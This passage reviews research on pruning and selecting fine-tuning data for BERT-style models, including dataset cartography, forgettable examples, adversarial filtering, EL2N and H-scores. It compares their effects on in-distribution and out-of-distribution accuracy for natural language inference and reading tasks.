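| MultiNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 90.2 / 65.0 | 89.8 / 64.6 | 89.5 / 65.3 | 90.1 / 66.9 |
| QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | 93.7 / 81.7 | 92.7 / 78.3 | 93.3 / 83.3 | 93.8 / 83.9 |

WSC is an older set of puzzles like those in WinoGrande, and NLI Diagnostics consists of hand-written sentence pairs. Adversarial SQuAD adds misleading sentences to the passages that contain the answers.

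On SNLI, discarding a random two thirds of the data lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.7 points. Choosing the ambiguous third instead of a random third made a difference of 0.9 points. On WinoGrande, training on a random third lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, and choosing the ambiguous third recovered 5.4 of them. A third of WinoGrande is only about 13,300 problems, so the model was probably still improving quickly with more data, and the choice of examples can matter more at that stage.

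On out-of-distribution tests, RoBERTa scored between 2.0 and 5.6 points higher when trained on the ambiguous third than on a random third. The QNLI result is the most convincing, since a gain of 5.6 points on a test of 5,324 items means about 300 more correct answers. WSC has only 424 items, so the 2.0-point gain there means only eight or nine more. The SNLI and MultiNLI figures are the best of three runs, while those for the other two datasets are averages over three seeds.

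When trained on the easiest third of WinoGrande (the examples with the highest confidence), RoBERTa scored 69.4% in-distribution and 83.9% on WSC, both lower than when it was trained on a random third.

### When every example is ambiguous

The method fails on small subsets. Swayamdipta and colleagues also trained on the most ambiguous 50%, 25%, 17%, 10%, 5% and 1% of WinoGrande. Models trained on 25% or more did well on both tests. At 17%, or about 6,900 problems, accuracy fell to chance, and restarting with new seeds did not help. With random subsets of the same sizes, accuracy declined gradually, and training failed only at 1%, or about 400 problems.

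A random subset of 6,900 problems gives the same number of training steps per pass as an ambiguous subset of the same size, so short training cannot be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it. Mosbach and colleagues fixed most failed runs on small sets by training longer, and Swayamdipta and colleagues do not report trying that.

Swayamdipta and colleagues also got RoBERTa to train successfully by replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy problems. It then scored higher in-distribution than it did when trained on the random subset. The remaining nine tenths must therefore have been usable, but the model needed some easy examples to get started. One possible reason is that ambiguous examples push the parameters in conflicting directions, while easy ones push them in a consistent direction for the first steps. However, the mixed subsets lost the out-of-distribution advantage,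 only matching the random subset on WSC or doing worse. Replacing too many ambiguous problems lowered accuracy on both tests, and the researchers left the best proportion as an open problem.

### Low confidence as a sign of wrong labels

Since many hard-to-learn examples seemed to be mislabelled, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether low confidence could reveal such errors. They flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande, choosing problems from the easy region, where the original labels were probably right, and retrained RoBERTa. The flipped problems then had lower confidence scores. A simple classifier using only these scores separated flipped from unflipped problems perfectly on a balanced test set.

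This classifier flagged 31 of about 40,000 problems in the original WinoGrande data. A similar experiment on SNLI flagged 15,000 of about 500,000 pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled samples of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. They found that 67% of the flagged WinoGrande problems had a wrong label or were too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. The figures for SNLI were 76% and 4%.

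Most of the flags were correct, but the classifier missed most of the faulty examples. If 4% of the unflagged SNLI pairs are faulty, it missed roughly 20,000 faulty pairs and caught about 11,000. The same calculation for WinoGrande gives about 5,200 missed and 21 caught. These estimates are rough because the samples contained at most 50 examples each. The classifier probably missed so many because it was trained on easy problems with flipped labels, whose errors are unusually obvious.

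Removing the flagged problems from WinoGrande made little difference to accuracy, as one would expect, since there were only 31 out of 40,000. The ambiguous third also contains errors, though training on it still produced good results. One of its problems states that Kayla dated many more people at once than Betty because one of the two was in an exclusive relationship, and the label wrongly gives Kayla as the one in the relationship.

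### Shortcuts in the training data

The main explanation for the out-of-distribution gains is that large datasets contain shortcuts, patterns that predict the label without requiring the skill the task is meant to test. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced many of them to the habits of the workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses. Given the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the worker wrote a vaguer sentence for entailment: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For the neutral hypothesis, the worker added a purpose, that she wants to provide for her family. For contradiction, the worker used a negation: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

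Such habits let a model guess the label without reading the premise. Gururangan and colleagues reached 67% on SNLI with a simple classifier that saw only words and word pairs from the hypothesis. In *How Hard is this Test Set?* (Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, 2024), RoBERTa reached 71.7% on SNLI and 61.4% on MultiNLI from the hypothesis alone, where guessing would give 33%. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of a contradiction. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in hypotheses written by language models instead of workers, and the clues partly carried over from one model's data to another's.

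Collecting more data in the same way does not dilute a shortcut. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, explain this with a two-way task and a word that should be equally common under both labels. Suppose that a biased writer discards an example with probability r whenever the word appears with one of the labels. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the share with the other label is

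1 ÷ (2 − r)

With r = 0.5 the share is two thirds, whether the dataset has a thousand examples or a million. A larger dataset only makes the bias easier to detect. To look for such biases in SNLI, Gardner and colleagues computed for each word

z = (p − 1/3) ÷ √((1/3 × 2/3) ÷ n)

where n is the number of times the word appears and p is the share of those appearances with a given label. A word that appears 900 times, 40% of them in contradictions, has a z of 4.2. This falls short of the threshold of about 5 that is needed when testing all 28,000 words in the vocabulary. With 1,800 appearances and the same 40%, z is 6.0, and the word counts as a shortcut.

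Because the test's result depends on the number of examples, Gardner and colleagues compared the ambiguous SNLI examples with a random sample of the same size, after balancing the labels. The ambiguous examples contained far fewer biased words, from giveaways such as "nobody" to common words with only a slight bias. This is direct evidence that selecting ambiguous examples removes shortcuts, but it does not prove that removing shortcuts caused the gains in accuracy.

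*WANLI* (2022), which used ambiguous examples as seeds for a new dataset, offers a reason for the link. Some examples, such as an entailment that contains "not", contradict a shortcut. A model that has picked up the shortcut gets such an example wrong at first and learns it only in later passes. The probability it gives the correct label therefore rises from low to high during training, which gives the example high variability.

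### Forgettable examples

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, searched for these counterexamples with a simpler measure. They call an example forgettable if the model gets it right at some point and wrong later, or never gets it right. They found such examples with deliberately weak models, including one that represents each sentence as the average of its word vectors. For that model, 63,390 of MultiNLI's 392,703 training pairs were forgettable.

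In the full set, 31.5% of contradictions have a word such as "not" or "never" in the hypothesis, compared with 10.4% of the other pairs. Among the forgettable pairs, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%, so negation is no longer evidence of contradiction.

Forgettable examples alone made a poor training set. The smaller BERT reached 68.2% on MultiNLI when trained on the 63,390 forgettable pairs and 79.9% when trained on as many random ones. When trained on the 17,748 pairs that BERT itself had forgotten or never learned, it reached only 49.6%, compared with 74.7% for a random subset of that size. The smallest ambiguous subsets failed in a similar way on WinoGrande.

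Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues therefore trained BERT on the full set first and then trained it for three more passes over the forgettable pairs. They tested it on HANS, which contains pairs of sentences that use nearly the same words, such as "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president". Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5% on HANS but fell from 84.4% to 83.1% on MultiNLI. Extra passes over random pairs raised the HANS score only to 63.6%, so most of the gain came from the choice of examples.

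Part of the improvement, however, came from a change in the threshold for choosing entailment. Ordinary BERT could already distinguish entailments from non-entailments on HANS, but it chose entailment far too often, and the extra passes corrected this. The same procedure brought no gain on Adversarial NLI, a set of pairs that people wrote to fool models, or on a version of MultiNLI's test data without the hypothesis clues.

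### Filtering out predictable examples

AFLite, the algorithm that Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced to filter WinoGrande, removes the examples that are easiest to predict. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a tenth of the data, set that tenth aside, and used the model to turn every remaining pair into a vector. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

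1. It splits the vectors at random many times, each time training a simple linear classifier on one part and testing it on the rest.
2. It gives each example a predictability score, the share of tests in which the classifiers got its label right.
3. It discards the examples with the highest scores and starts again, until too few predictable examples remain or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

The filtered set contained 182,000 pairs. RoBERTa was tested on one group of HANS pairs, in which the hypothesis repeats a continuous stretch of the premise. It scored 46.3% after training on the filtered set, 28.2% with the full set and 19.6% with a random subset of the same size as the filtered one. These test pairs were all non-entailments, so a model that chose entailment less often would also have scored higher. Results on NLI Diagnostics were mixed. On questions that require world knowledge,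 the random subset did best, with 56.4% against 53.9% for the filtered set.

Le Bras and colleagues also filtered SNLI more strictly, down to 92,000 training pairs, and applied the same filter to the test data. RoBERTa's accuracy when given only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, still well above chance. Human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. The filter probably removed many sound but easy pairs and kept a larger share of the mislabeled ones, since a wrong label is hard to predict.

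Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that filtering can be complete. They argue that stronger models will exploit ever smaller correlations, and that a perfectly balanced dataset would lose useful information about common sense and the world. A film review containing the word "amazing" is usually favourable, and a system for sorting real reviews should probably use that.

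### Later tests with other models and tasks

Mandal (2025), in *When is dataset cartography ineffective?*, found no benefit on SQuAD, the dataset from which QNLI derives, where a model has to pick out the answer to a question from a passage. Mandal used ELECTRA-small, which is much smaller than RoBERTa, and tested it on ordinary passages and on two versions with misleading sentences added. In one example, the question asks when the Denver Broncos won their third Super Bowl title. An added sentence gives 1990 as the year of another team's third "Champ Bowl" title, and the model answers 1990.

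The scores below are F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Part of Mandal's paper appears to swap the captions for the two adversarial tests, so the column labels here are based on its baseline model's scores.

| Training data | Ordinary passages | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 86.1 | 70.3 | 60.7 |
| Random third | 82.7 | 66.0 | 55.1 |
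| Easy third | 81.0 | 63.4 | 52.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 81.6 | 63.5 | 51.9 |
| Hard third | 80.3 | 65.5 | 56.6 |

Training on the ambiguous third gave lower scores than training on the random third on all three tests, by 1.1 to 3.2 points. Mandal trained only one model on each subset, so some of these differences may be noise, but none suggests a gain. Mandal attributes the result to SQuAD's shortcuts being subtler than SNLI's. But on QNLI, which uses SQuAD's questions and passages in a simpler format, training on the ambiguous third had scored 5.6 points higher than training on the random third on the adversarial test. The task's format or the choice of model must therefore explain the different results.

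The experiments by Du and colleagues suggest that the choice of scoring model matters a great deal. They used different models to score the examples in MultiNLI, then trained DeBERTaV3-large on the third that each model's scores marked as ambiguous. The last column averages their results over the three rounds of Adversarial NLI.

| Model that scored the examples | Its own accuracy on MultiNLI | DeBERTaV3-large on MultiNLI | DeBERTaV3-large on Adversarial NLI |
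|---|---|---|---|
| None (full set) | – | 91.2 | 49.0 |
| TinyBERT | 67.3 | 89.3 | 36.8 |
| ELECTRA-small | 82.1 | 90.8 | 42.6 |
| BERT-large | 86.3 | 89.4 | 51.8 |
| DeBERTaV3-small | 87.8 | 90.8 | 49.3 |
| ELECTRA-base | 88.5 | 90.3 | 50.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.9 | 90.3 | 50.2 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 91.2 | 90.9 | 49.0 |

When the ambiguous third was selected with scores from ELECTRA-small, the model Mandal used, accuracy on Adversarial NLI was more than six points lower than with the full set. Du and colleagues explain that a weak model learns easy examples slowly, so the probability it gives their correct labels climbs from pass to pass and varies widely. It never learns the difficult examples, so their probabilities stay near zero and vary little. The "ambiguous" third is therefore mostly easy examples, which are enough for MultiNLI's own test but not for Adversarial NLI. The same thing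 may have happened on SQuAD, and rerunning that experiment with scores from a larger model would settle it.

This also explains why Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues could successfully use even weaker models. Their forgettable examples include ones the model never gets right, whereas a high-variability subset leaves most of those out.

The table only partly supports the original recipe. When DeBERTaV3-large scored its own training data, as RoBERTa had done in 2020, the ambiguous third did no better on Adversarial NLI than the full set. Scores from BERT-large gave the largest gain, 2.8 points, but lowered the MultiNLI result by 1.8 points. Du and colleagues had tuned their settings for the full set, which slightly disadvantaged the subsets.

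Other attempts have also had mixed results. *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (2022) reports excellent out-of-distribution performance from subsets with many ambiguous and few hard examples. Cosma and colleagues found the opposite on a stress test, a collection of pairs altered to cause errors, for example with misspellings or irrelevant negations. RoBERTa scored 66.6% after training on the ambiguous third of SNLI and 70.4% after training on the full set. For MultiNLI, the scores were 72.2% and 75.1%. Cosma and colleagues did not train on a random third for comparison, so the lower scores may be due to the smaller number of examples.

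Sar-Shalom and Schwartz (2023), in *Curating Datasets for Better Performance with Example Training Dynamics*, repeated the 2020 recipe with DeBERTa-large on six datasets and five seeds. They trained on the ambiguous third for as many steps as on the full set. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose on six of eight tests, but the average gain over all eight was only 0.6 points. In-distribution accuracy fell on five of the six datasets. It dropped from 84.0% to 80.7% on WinoGrande and from 87.0% to 63.8% on BoolQ, where always answering yes would score about the same. A third of BoolQ is only about 3,100 questions, and RoBERTa had already failed to train on the 6,900 most ambiguous WinoGrande problems.

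Sar-Shalom and Schwartz got better results by keeping the full set and including the most ambiguous quarter three times. They also changed how they measured variability, using five separate runs of one pass each so that a model's memory of an example from an earlier pass could not affect that example's score. Accuracy improved on all 14 tests, by an average of 0.35 points in-distribution and 0.95 points out of distribution.

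## Removing the easiest and the hardest examples from BERT and RoBERTa training sets

The easiest and hardest training examples both seem dispensable, since the easiest barely change the model's parameters and many of the hardest have wrong labels. Experiments with BERT, RoBERTa and the newer OPT-350M suggest that training on the hardest examples does most of the harm. How many of them to remove depends on the dataset and on how many easy examples remain.

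### From a gradient to a difficulty score

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, started from the effect that one training example has on the others. A training step moves the parameters by the sum of the gradients of all the examples in the batch. If one example drops out, its gradient drops out of the sum, and the loss on any other example falls slightly faster or slower. Paul and colleagues showed that

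change in speed ≤ c × |g|

where |g| is the length, or norm, of the missing gradient and c does not depend on which example is missing. An example with a short gradient therefore cannot have much influence at that step. A long gradient guarantees nothing, because several long gradients may cancel out. The GraNd score, short for "gradient norm", is |g| averaged over several training runs.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2022), in *BERT on a Data Diet*, brought the score to language models. They computed it only for the classification layer, which starts from random weights, and there the gradient has a simple form. For each label k, it is the error signal (probability p minus right answer y) multiplied by the summary vector x:

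gₖ = (pₖ − yₖ) × x

The norm of the whole gradient is then

|g| = √(Σ (pₖ − yₖ)²) × |x|

The square root is the EL2N ("error L2 norm") score. Researchers also average it over several runs. Within the classification layer, GraNd and EL2N differ only by the length of the summary vector. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, derives the same formula for a network with a single layer. EL2N takes less compute because it needs only the model's predictions.

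Take a pair of sentences whose correct label is entailment. If the model gives entailment a probability of 0.7, neutral 0.2 and contradiction 0.1, then

EL2N = √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.37

Now suppose that the label is entailment but the model gives contradiction 0.98 and the other two labels 0.01 each:

EL2N = √(0.99² + 0.01² + 0.98²) = 1.39

The highest possible score is √2, or about 1.41, which occurs only when the model is completely certain of a label other than the one in the dataset. A high EL2N score therefore means much the same as low confidence in *Dataset Cartography*, except that EL2N averages over separate runs at one point in training, while confidence averages over the epochs of one run.

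Fayyaz and colleagues list the MultiNLI pairs with the highest and lowest scores. One high-scoring pair, at 1.410, has a premise from a telephone conversation that ends "you were very fortunate" and the hypothesis "You were very unfortunate." Its label is entailment, which is obviously a mistake. The three lowest-scoring pairs on the list are all contradictions with "none", "not" or "no" in the hypothesis, such as "Many of them did" and "None of them did", which has a score of 0.002. The easy end of the ranking therefore includes examples that a model can solve with the negation shortcut. In AG News, the highest-scoring example is a report, labeled as business, about the rapper Snoop Dogg joining a football practice.

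### Early scores and lopsided classes

Paul and colleagues tested their scores on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Using EL2N scores taken a few passes into training, they removed half the images without losing accuracy. The first version of their paper also reported good results with GraNd scores from untrained networks. Kirsch could not reproduce that result and traced it to a software bug that loaded the most recently saved network instead of the untrained one. Paul and colleagues have since corrected the paper.

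Early scores also failed with BERT. Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT on the highest-scoring 70% of MultiNLI and the highest-scoring 50% of AG News, varying the step at which they took the scores. Subsets based on the earliest scores did worse than random subsets of the same size. The scores became usable after about 500 steps on AG News and took longer on MultiNLI. For their other experiments, they took the scores after one full pass through the training data, which is 3,750 steps on AG News and 12,272 on MultiNLI.

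They present this as a difference between language and vision, but Kirsch's correction leaves little difference, because scores from untrained networks also fail on images. The image scores in the main comparison came from pass 20 of about 200, a tenth of the way through training. One pass of BERT's five is a fifth of the way through.

The early subsets of MultiNLI contained very unequal numbers of the three labels, probably because a model that has barely started training gives nearly the same probabilities to every input. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model gives every pair a probability of 0.40 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.25 for contradiction. EL2N is then 0.74 for every entailment pair, 0.80 for every neutral pair and 0.92 for every contradiction pair. Each label makes up about a third of MultiNLI, so the highest-scoring 70% would contain all the contradiction pairs,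 all the neutral pairs and only a tenth of the entailment pairs. At this stage the score measures the model's initial bias towards one label and contains almost no information about the individual pairs.

Later scores can also skew the classes, because some classes are harder than others. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several pruning methods on images. One method, which scores images by how much the predictions fluctuate, removed entire classes when it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Its average accuracy was among the best, because it did poorly on the hardest classes but well on the rest. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) found that pruning made classes more unequal whether it removed easy or hard images. To correct this, *DRoP* sets a quota for each class, larger where the model makes more errors, and then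 chooses images at random within the class.

Training on the hardest examples still gives poor results when the classes are balanced. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT on subsets of a version of MultiNLI with about 206,000 training pairs. They took equal numbers from each class and trained on every subset for the same number of steps, so class imbalance and short training can't explain the differences. Each cell gives average accuracy, followed by accuracy on the worst of six groups. The groups divide the pairs by which of the three labels they have and whether they contain a negation word.

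| Subset, by EL2N score | 40% of the data | 60% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.8 / 60.5 | 80.1 / 58.0 |
| Hardest | 61.5 / 46.0 | 73.9 / 65.3 |
| Middle | 79.0 / 61.8 | 80.4 / 55.2 |
| Easiest | 78.1 / 46.0 | 80.4 / 54.5 |
| Spread over all levels | 74.7 / 65.6 | 79.6 / 65.0 |

Compared with training on a random subset, training on only the hardest 40% of examples lowered average accuracy by 17 points. Training on the easiest 40% lowered average accuracy by less than one point but worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points, which suggests that the model relied on negation words. The most useful subset may be the 60% spread over all levels of difficulty, which raised worst-group accuracy by seven points and lowered the average by only half a point. The worst-group figures are noisy, though. The random subset's worst-group accuracy fell from 60.5% to 58.0% as the subset grew, and the smallest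 group has only 1,521 training pairs.

### Deleting the top 4%

Fayyaz and colleagues found the same weakness in hard subsets of the full MultiNLI. They trained BERT on subsets of different sizes, made up of the examples that scored highest at the end of the first pass. These subsets did worse than random ones until they contained about 60% of the data, and better from 70% upwards. On AG News, high-scoring subsets beat random ones even at small sizes. On both datasets, high-scoring subsets did not match the full set until they contained most of the data.

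Wrong labels may explain why training on small subsets of hard examples works so badly, because removing easy examples can concentrate the errors. Suppose that 5% of a dataset's labels are wrong and that all of those examples have high scores. They make up 7% of the subset when the top 70% remains, 12.5% when the top 40% remains and half when only the top 10% remains. Paul and colleagues had seen signs of this on CIFAR-10. When they kept 40% of the images, the best subset left out the 500 or so with the highest scores, and after they randomised a tenth of the labels, the best subset left out more of the highest-scoring images.

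Fayyaz and colleagues therefore started from the top-scoring 70% of examples and removed those with the very highest scores. Removing a small share raised accuracy on both datasets. On MultiNLI, BERT did better with the top 70% minus the hardest 4% (about 15,700 pairs) than with the full set. That subset contains 66% of the data, or about 259,000 pairs. On AG News, a 67% subset only matched the full set.

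The MultiNLI result is encouraging but may be slightly inflated. Fayyaz and colleagues tried several cut-offs, kept the best of five passes for each, and reported results on the same validation examples used to pick the best pass, instead of on a separate test set.

The method also saves little or no computing time when only one model is trained. Scoring the examples takes five runs of one pass each, as much computation as a complete fine-tuning run. Training for five passes on 66% of the data then adds the equivalent of 3.3 passes over the full set, for a total of 8.3 passes instead of 5. Scores from a single run have a rank correlation of 0.93 with the five-run average, and using only one run would reduce the total to 4.3 passes, 14% fewer than ordinary fine-tuning.

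### Examples the model gets right in some runs

Percentages such as 70% and 4% have to come from somewhere, and trying out several for each dataset is expensive. Tayaranian, Mozafari and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pruning of Fine-tuning Datasets for Transformer-based Language Models*, proposed a score that sets the size of the subset by itself. They fine-tune a model six times with different seeds, usually for three passes, and record after each pass whether the model gets each training example right. The H-score is the number of runs in which it was right after every pass:

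H = Σ over runs (Π over passes of [right])

The bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so one mistake makes that run's product 0. If the model gets an example right after all three passes in four runs, and wrong at least once in each of the other two, the example has an H-score of 4.

Tayaranian and colleagues remove the examples with a score of 6, which the model always gets right, and those with a score of 0. They write in their introduction that a score of 0 means the model never classified the example correctly, but their formula also gives a 0 to any example that the model gets wrong after the first pass of every run and right from then on.

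They tested the remaining examples, which had scores from 1 to 5, on five tasks with two models. The models were the larger RoBERTa and OPT-350M, which has about 350 million parameters and was trained by Meta to predict the next word. SQuAD v2 extends the original SQuAD with unanswerable questions. The table gives F1 for SQuAD v2 and accuracy for the other tasks, averaged over three runs. The "most variable" column follows the recipe for ambiguous examples in *Dataset Cartography*, and the three subsets in each row of the table are the same size.

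| Model and task | Data kept | H-scores 1 to 5 | Random | Most variable | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 27% | 90.6 | 89.7 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 21% | 92.5 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 92.3 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 24% | 95.8 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| RoBERTa, RACE | 62% | 83.0 | 82.4 | 43.2 | 84.7 |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD v2 | 47% | 87.7 | 86.6 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| OPT-350M, MultiNLI | 35% | 83.5 | 81.7 | 55.3 | 84.0 |
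| OPT-350M, SNLI | 26% | 90.1 | 88.0 | 85.5 | 89.8 |
| OPT-350M, SST-2 | 21% | 94.0 | 92.8 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| OPT-350M, RACE | 22% | 79.7 | 76.1 | 46.0 | 79.3 |
| OPT-350M, SQuAD v2 | 45% | 66.5 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 67.0 |

On average, the method kept 33% of the data, and models trained on that subset scored 0.1 points higher than models trained on the full set. A difference that small could easily be noise. The comparison with random subsets is more convincing, because the selected examples did better in all ten cases, by an average of 0.8 points for RoBERTa and 1.9 for OPT-350M. Most of the data was redundant either way, since RoBERTa lost only 0.3 points on MultiNLI when trained on a random 27% of the examples.

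The right subset size varies between tasks. RoBERTa trained on only 27% of MultiNLI matched the result from the full set. On RACE, the questions from English exams, a 26% subset chosen by H-score reached 78.7% accuracy, nearly six points below the full set and no better than a random subset of that size. This supports using the model's record to set the size, although the 62% subset chosen this way for RACE still scored 1.7 points below the full set.

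The RACE result for OPT-350M, where training on 22% of the data matched the accuracy of training on the full set, should be read with more caution. Tayaranian and colleagues turned each possible answer to an exam question into a separate item, which the model had to mark true or false. With four answers to a question, a model that always chose "false" would be right on 75% of the items. Training on the full set gave 79.3%, so the model had learned little about the task.

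#### What the hardest examples do to a small subset

To find out which scores matter, Tayaranian and colleagues trained OPT-350M on MultiNLI subsets covering every possible combination of the seven scores. Trained on examples with scores of 1 to 4, the model reached 81% accuracy. Adding the examples with a score of 0 lowered accuracy to 43%, while adding those with a score of 5 instead raised it to 83%.

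The examples with a score of 0 are harmful only in some mixtures. The full set contains all of them and reached 84%, and any subset that kept all the examples with a score of 6 lost little accuracy. The damage appeared when the examples with a score of 6 were removed, and it was worse when those with a score of 5 were missing too. Swayamdipta and colleagues had found something similar on WinoGrande, where replacing a tenth of a small ambiguous subset with easy problems made training work again. Anyone who removes the easy examples should therefore remove the hardest ones as well, or keep some of the easy ones.

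Some of the low scores in these experiments came from models that learned the labels backwards, not from failed training. RoBERTa scored 51% after training on the most variable 5% of SST-2, which is about chance on a task with two answers. OPT-350M scored 17%, far below chance, after training on a subset of similar size. It had learned to call favourable reviews unfavourable and the reverse, so reversing its answers would have given 83%. The subset probably consists largely of examples whose labels conflict with the usual cues, because either the label is wrong or the wording is misleading. Training on such examples can make a word like "amazing" evidence of a bad review. Dharmasiri and colleagues found a similar reversal with BERT on a two-way toxic comment detection task, where its accuracy averaged 11% after training on a small subset with the highest EL2N scores.

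On RACE, RoBERTa trained on the most variable 62% of the training examples averaged 43.2% accuracy over three runs, with a standard deviation of 34.8 points. These figures are consistent with one run at about 83% and two at about 23%, close to chance. The average therefore seems to combine one successful run with two in which the model failed to train.

The exception is SQuAD v2, where RoBERTa scored highest when trained on the most variable 47% of examples, 1.2 points above the full set and 1.5 above a random subset. Mandal, using the much smaller ELECTRA-small, had found that ambiguous examples did worse than random ones on the original SQuAD. The new result supports the suspicion that the weak scoring model caused Mandal's poor result, although the two versions of SQuAD differ and Tayaranian and colleagues tested only ordinary passages.

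In their account of earlier work, Tayaranian and colleagues mistakenly state that *Dataset Cartography*, by Swayamdipta and colleagues, proposes removing the most ambiguous examples, when it recommends keeping them. The mistake does not affect the comparison in the table, which follows the original method and keeps the examples with the highest variability.

#### Costs and missing tests

The strict rule of "right after every pass" matters. Tayaranian and colleagues also tried a looser score that credits a run even if the model learns an example late, as long as it never forgets it afterwards. More examples then reached the top score of 6 and were removed. This left RoBERTa with 17% of MultiNLI instead of 27%, and its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 76.5%. Examples that take a second pass to learn therefore seem worth keeping.

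Scoring the examples takes six runs of three passes each, or 18 passes over the full set, before pruning begins. Each later run on a third of the data saves the equivalent of two full passes, so it takes nine such runs to recover the compute spent on scoring. Fewer scoring runs take less compute but are less reliable. With two instead of six, RoBERTa's average accuracy on SNLI fell to 52%, with a standard deviation of 34 points.

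Tayaranian and colleagues suggest using the subsets in neural architecture search, in which engineers train many networks to find a good design. They also report that a subset size that suits one model does not suit another. This could be a problem for architecture search, because each candidate design is a different model. Paul and colleagues found that EL2N scores from one image network worked for another, but nobody has shown this for H-scores.

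The larger gap is that Tayaranian and colleagues leave out-of-distribution tests to future work. An example that contradicts a shortcut gets an H-score of 0 if the model learns it only after the first pass in every run, and the method then discards it along with the labelling mistakes. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues improved BERT's results on HANS by training longer on examples of this kind, so removing them could make a model rely more on shortcuts without changing its ordinary test score.

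### Choosing examples by their words alone

All of these scores require training on the full set before any examples are removed. Some methods prune during fine-tuning, which avoids a separate scoring run. With one of them, *TED* (2024), BERT scored 83.1% on MultiNLI at a pruning ratio of 70%, compared with 84.4% when trained on the full set.

Nguyen and He (2025), in *Swift Cross-Dataset Pruning*, do without a trained model altogether. They describe each example by the words it contains, using an old technique from search engines called TF-IDF. Each word gets a weight:

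weight = (share of the example's words) × log(N ÷ (1 + number of examples containing the word))

N is the number of examples in the dataset. In QNLI, with about 105,000 pairs, a word that appears once in a ten-word pair and in nine pairs overall has a weight of 0.1 × ln(10,500), or 0.93. If the word appears in 95,000 pairs, as "the" might, its weight is 0.01. The weights of all the words in the vocabulary form the example's vector.

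The method then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, and scores each example by its distance from that point. What it does next depends on how many examples will remain:

- If 1,500 or fewer will remain, it keeps those farthest from the median.
- If more will remain, it divides the range of distances into 100 bands of equal width and draws the same number at random from each, taking everything from bands that are too small.

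Ranking a dataset this way takes seconds, compared with about an hour for methods that train a model first. Unlike the difficulty scores, it also needs no labels, so in principle an engineer could use it to choose which examples to label.

The QNLI pairs farthest from the median are short and contain rare words, such as the question "Who wrote Carmen?" paired with a sentence about the opera's premiere. The nearest pairs are long, and two of the five nearest share the same sentence about the Allied countries in the Second World War. Distance from the median is therefore not the same as difficulty, and the method mainly ensures variety in length and vocabulary, a rough form of coverage.

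Nguyen and He fine-tuned DistilBERT three times on each subset. The table shows their results with 30% of the data. The figures are accuracy, except for CoLA, where 100 means perfect agreement with the labels and 0 means no relation to them.

| Task | Examples kept | Highest EL2N | Random | Swift Cross-Dataset Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 750 | 44.0 | 54.8 | 57.4 |
| MRPC | 1,100 | 68.4 | 75.0 | 75.7 |
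| CoLA | 2,600 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 43.4 |
| SST-2 | 20,200 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| SWAG (choosing how a scene continues) | 22,100 | 28.1 | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| QNLI | 31,500 | 66.5 | 85.3 | 85.5 |

Selecting the examples with the highest EL2N scores was worse than random selection on all six tasks, and on SWAG, which has four options per question, it was barely better than guessing. Swift Cross-Dataset Pruning was better than random selection on all six, but usually by less than a point. Its gain was large only on CoLA, and on MRPC and QNLI it was smaller than the variation between runs.

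Even the small gains may be overstated. When Nguyen and He removed only 10% of QNLI, the random subset scored 87.4%, while all five selection methods scored between 89.0% and 89.4%. Any two subsets of that size share at least eight ninths of their examples, and the five methods choose in very different ways, so the choice of examples is unlikely to explain why random selection alone fell behind by 1.5 points or more. The same pattern appears on SWAG. The random runs may have differed in another way, such as their training settings.

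The rule for small subsets rests on little evidence. Only three of the tested subsets had 1,500 examples or fewer, two from RTE and one from MRPC. With 30% of RTE, the method beat random selection by 4.3 points on BERT and 4.7 on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, but did worse than random selection by 1.8 points on XLNet and 3.3 on RoBERTa. RTE's validation set has 277 pairs, so a difference of 3.3 points is nine pairs. Several accuracies in this comparison are 52.7%, the score for always giving the more common answer, which suggests that those models had not trained properly. At DistilBERT's settings, three passes over 750 pairs in batches of 32 give only about 70 steps, and Mosbach and colleagues needed 20 passes to make training on RTE reliable.

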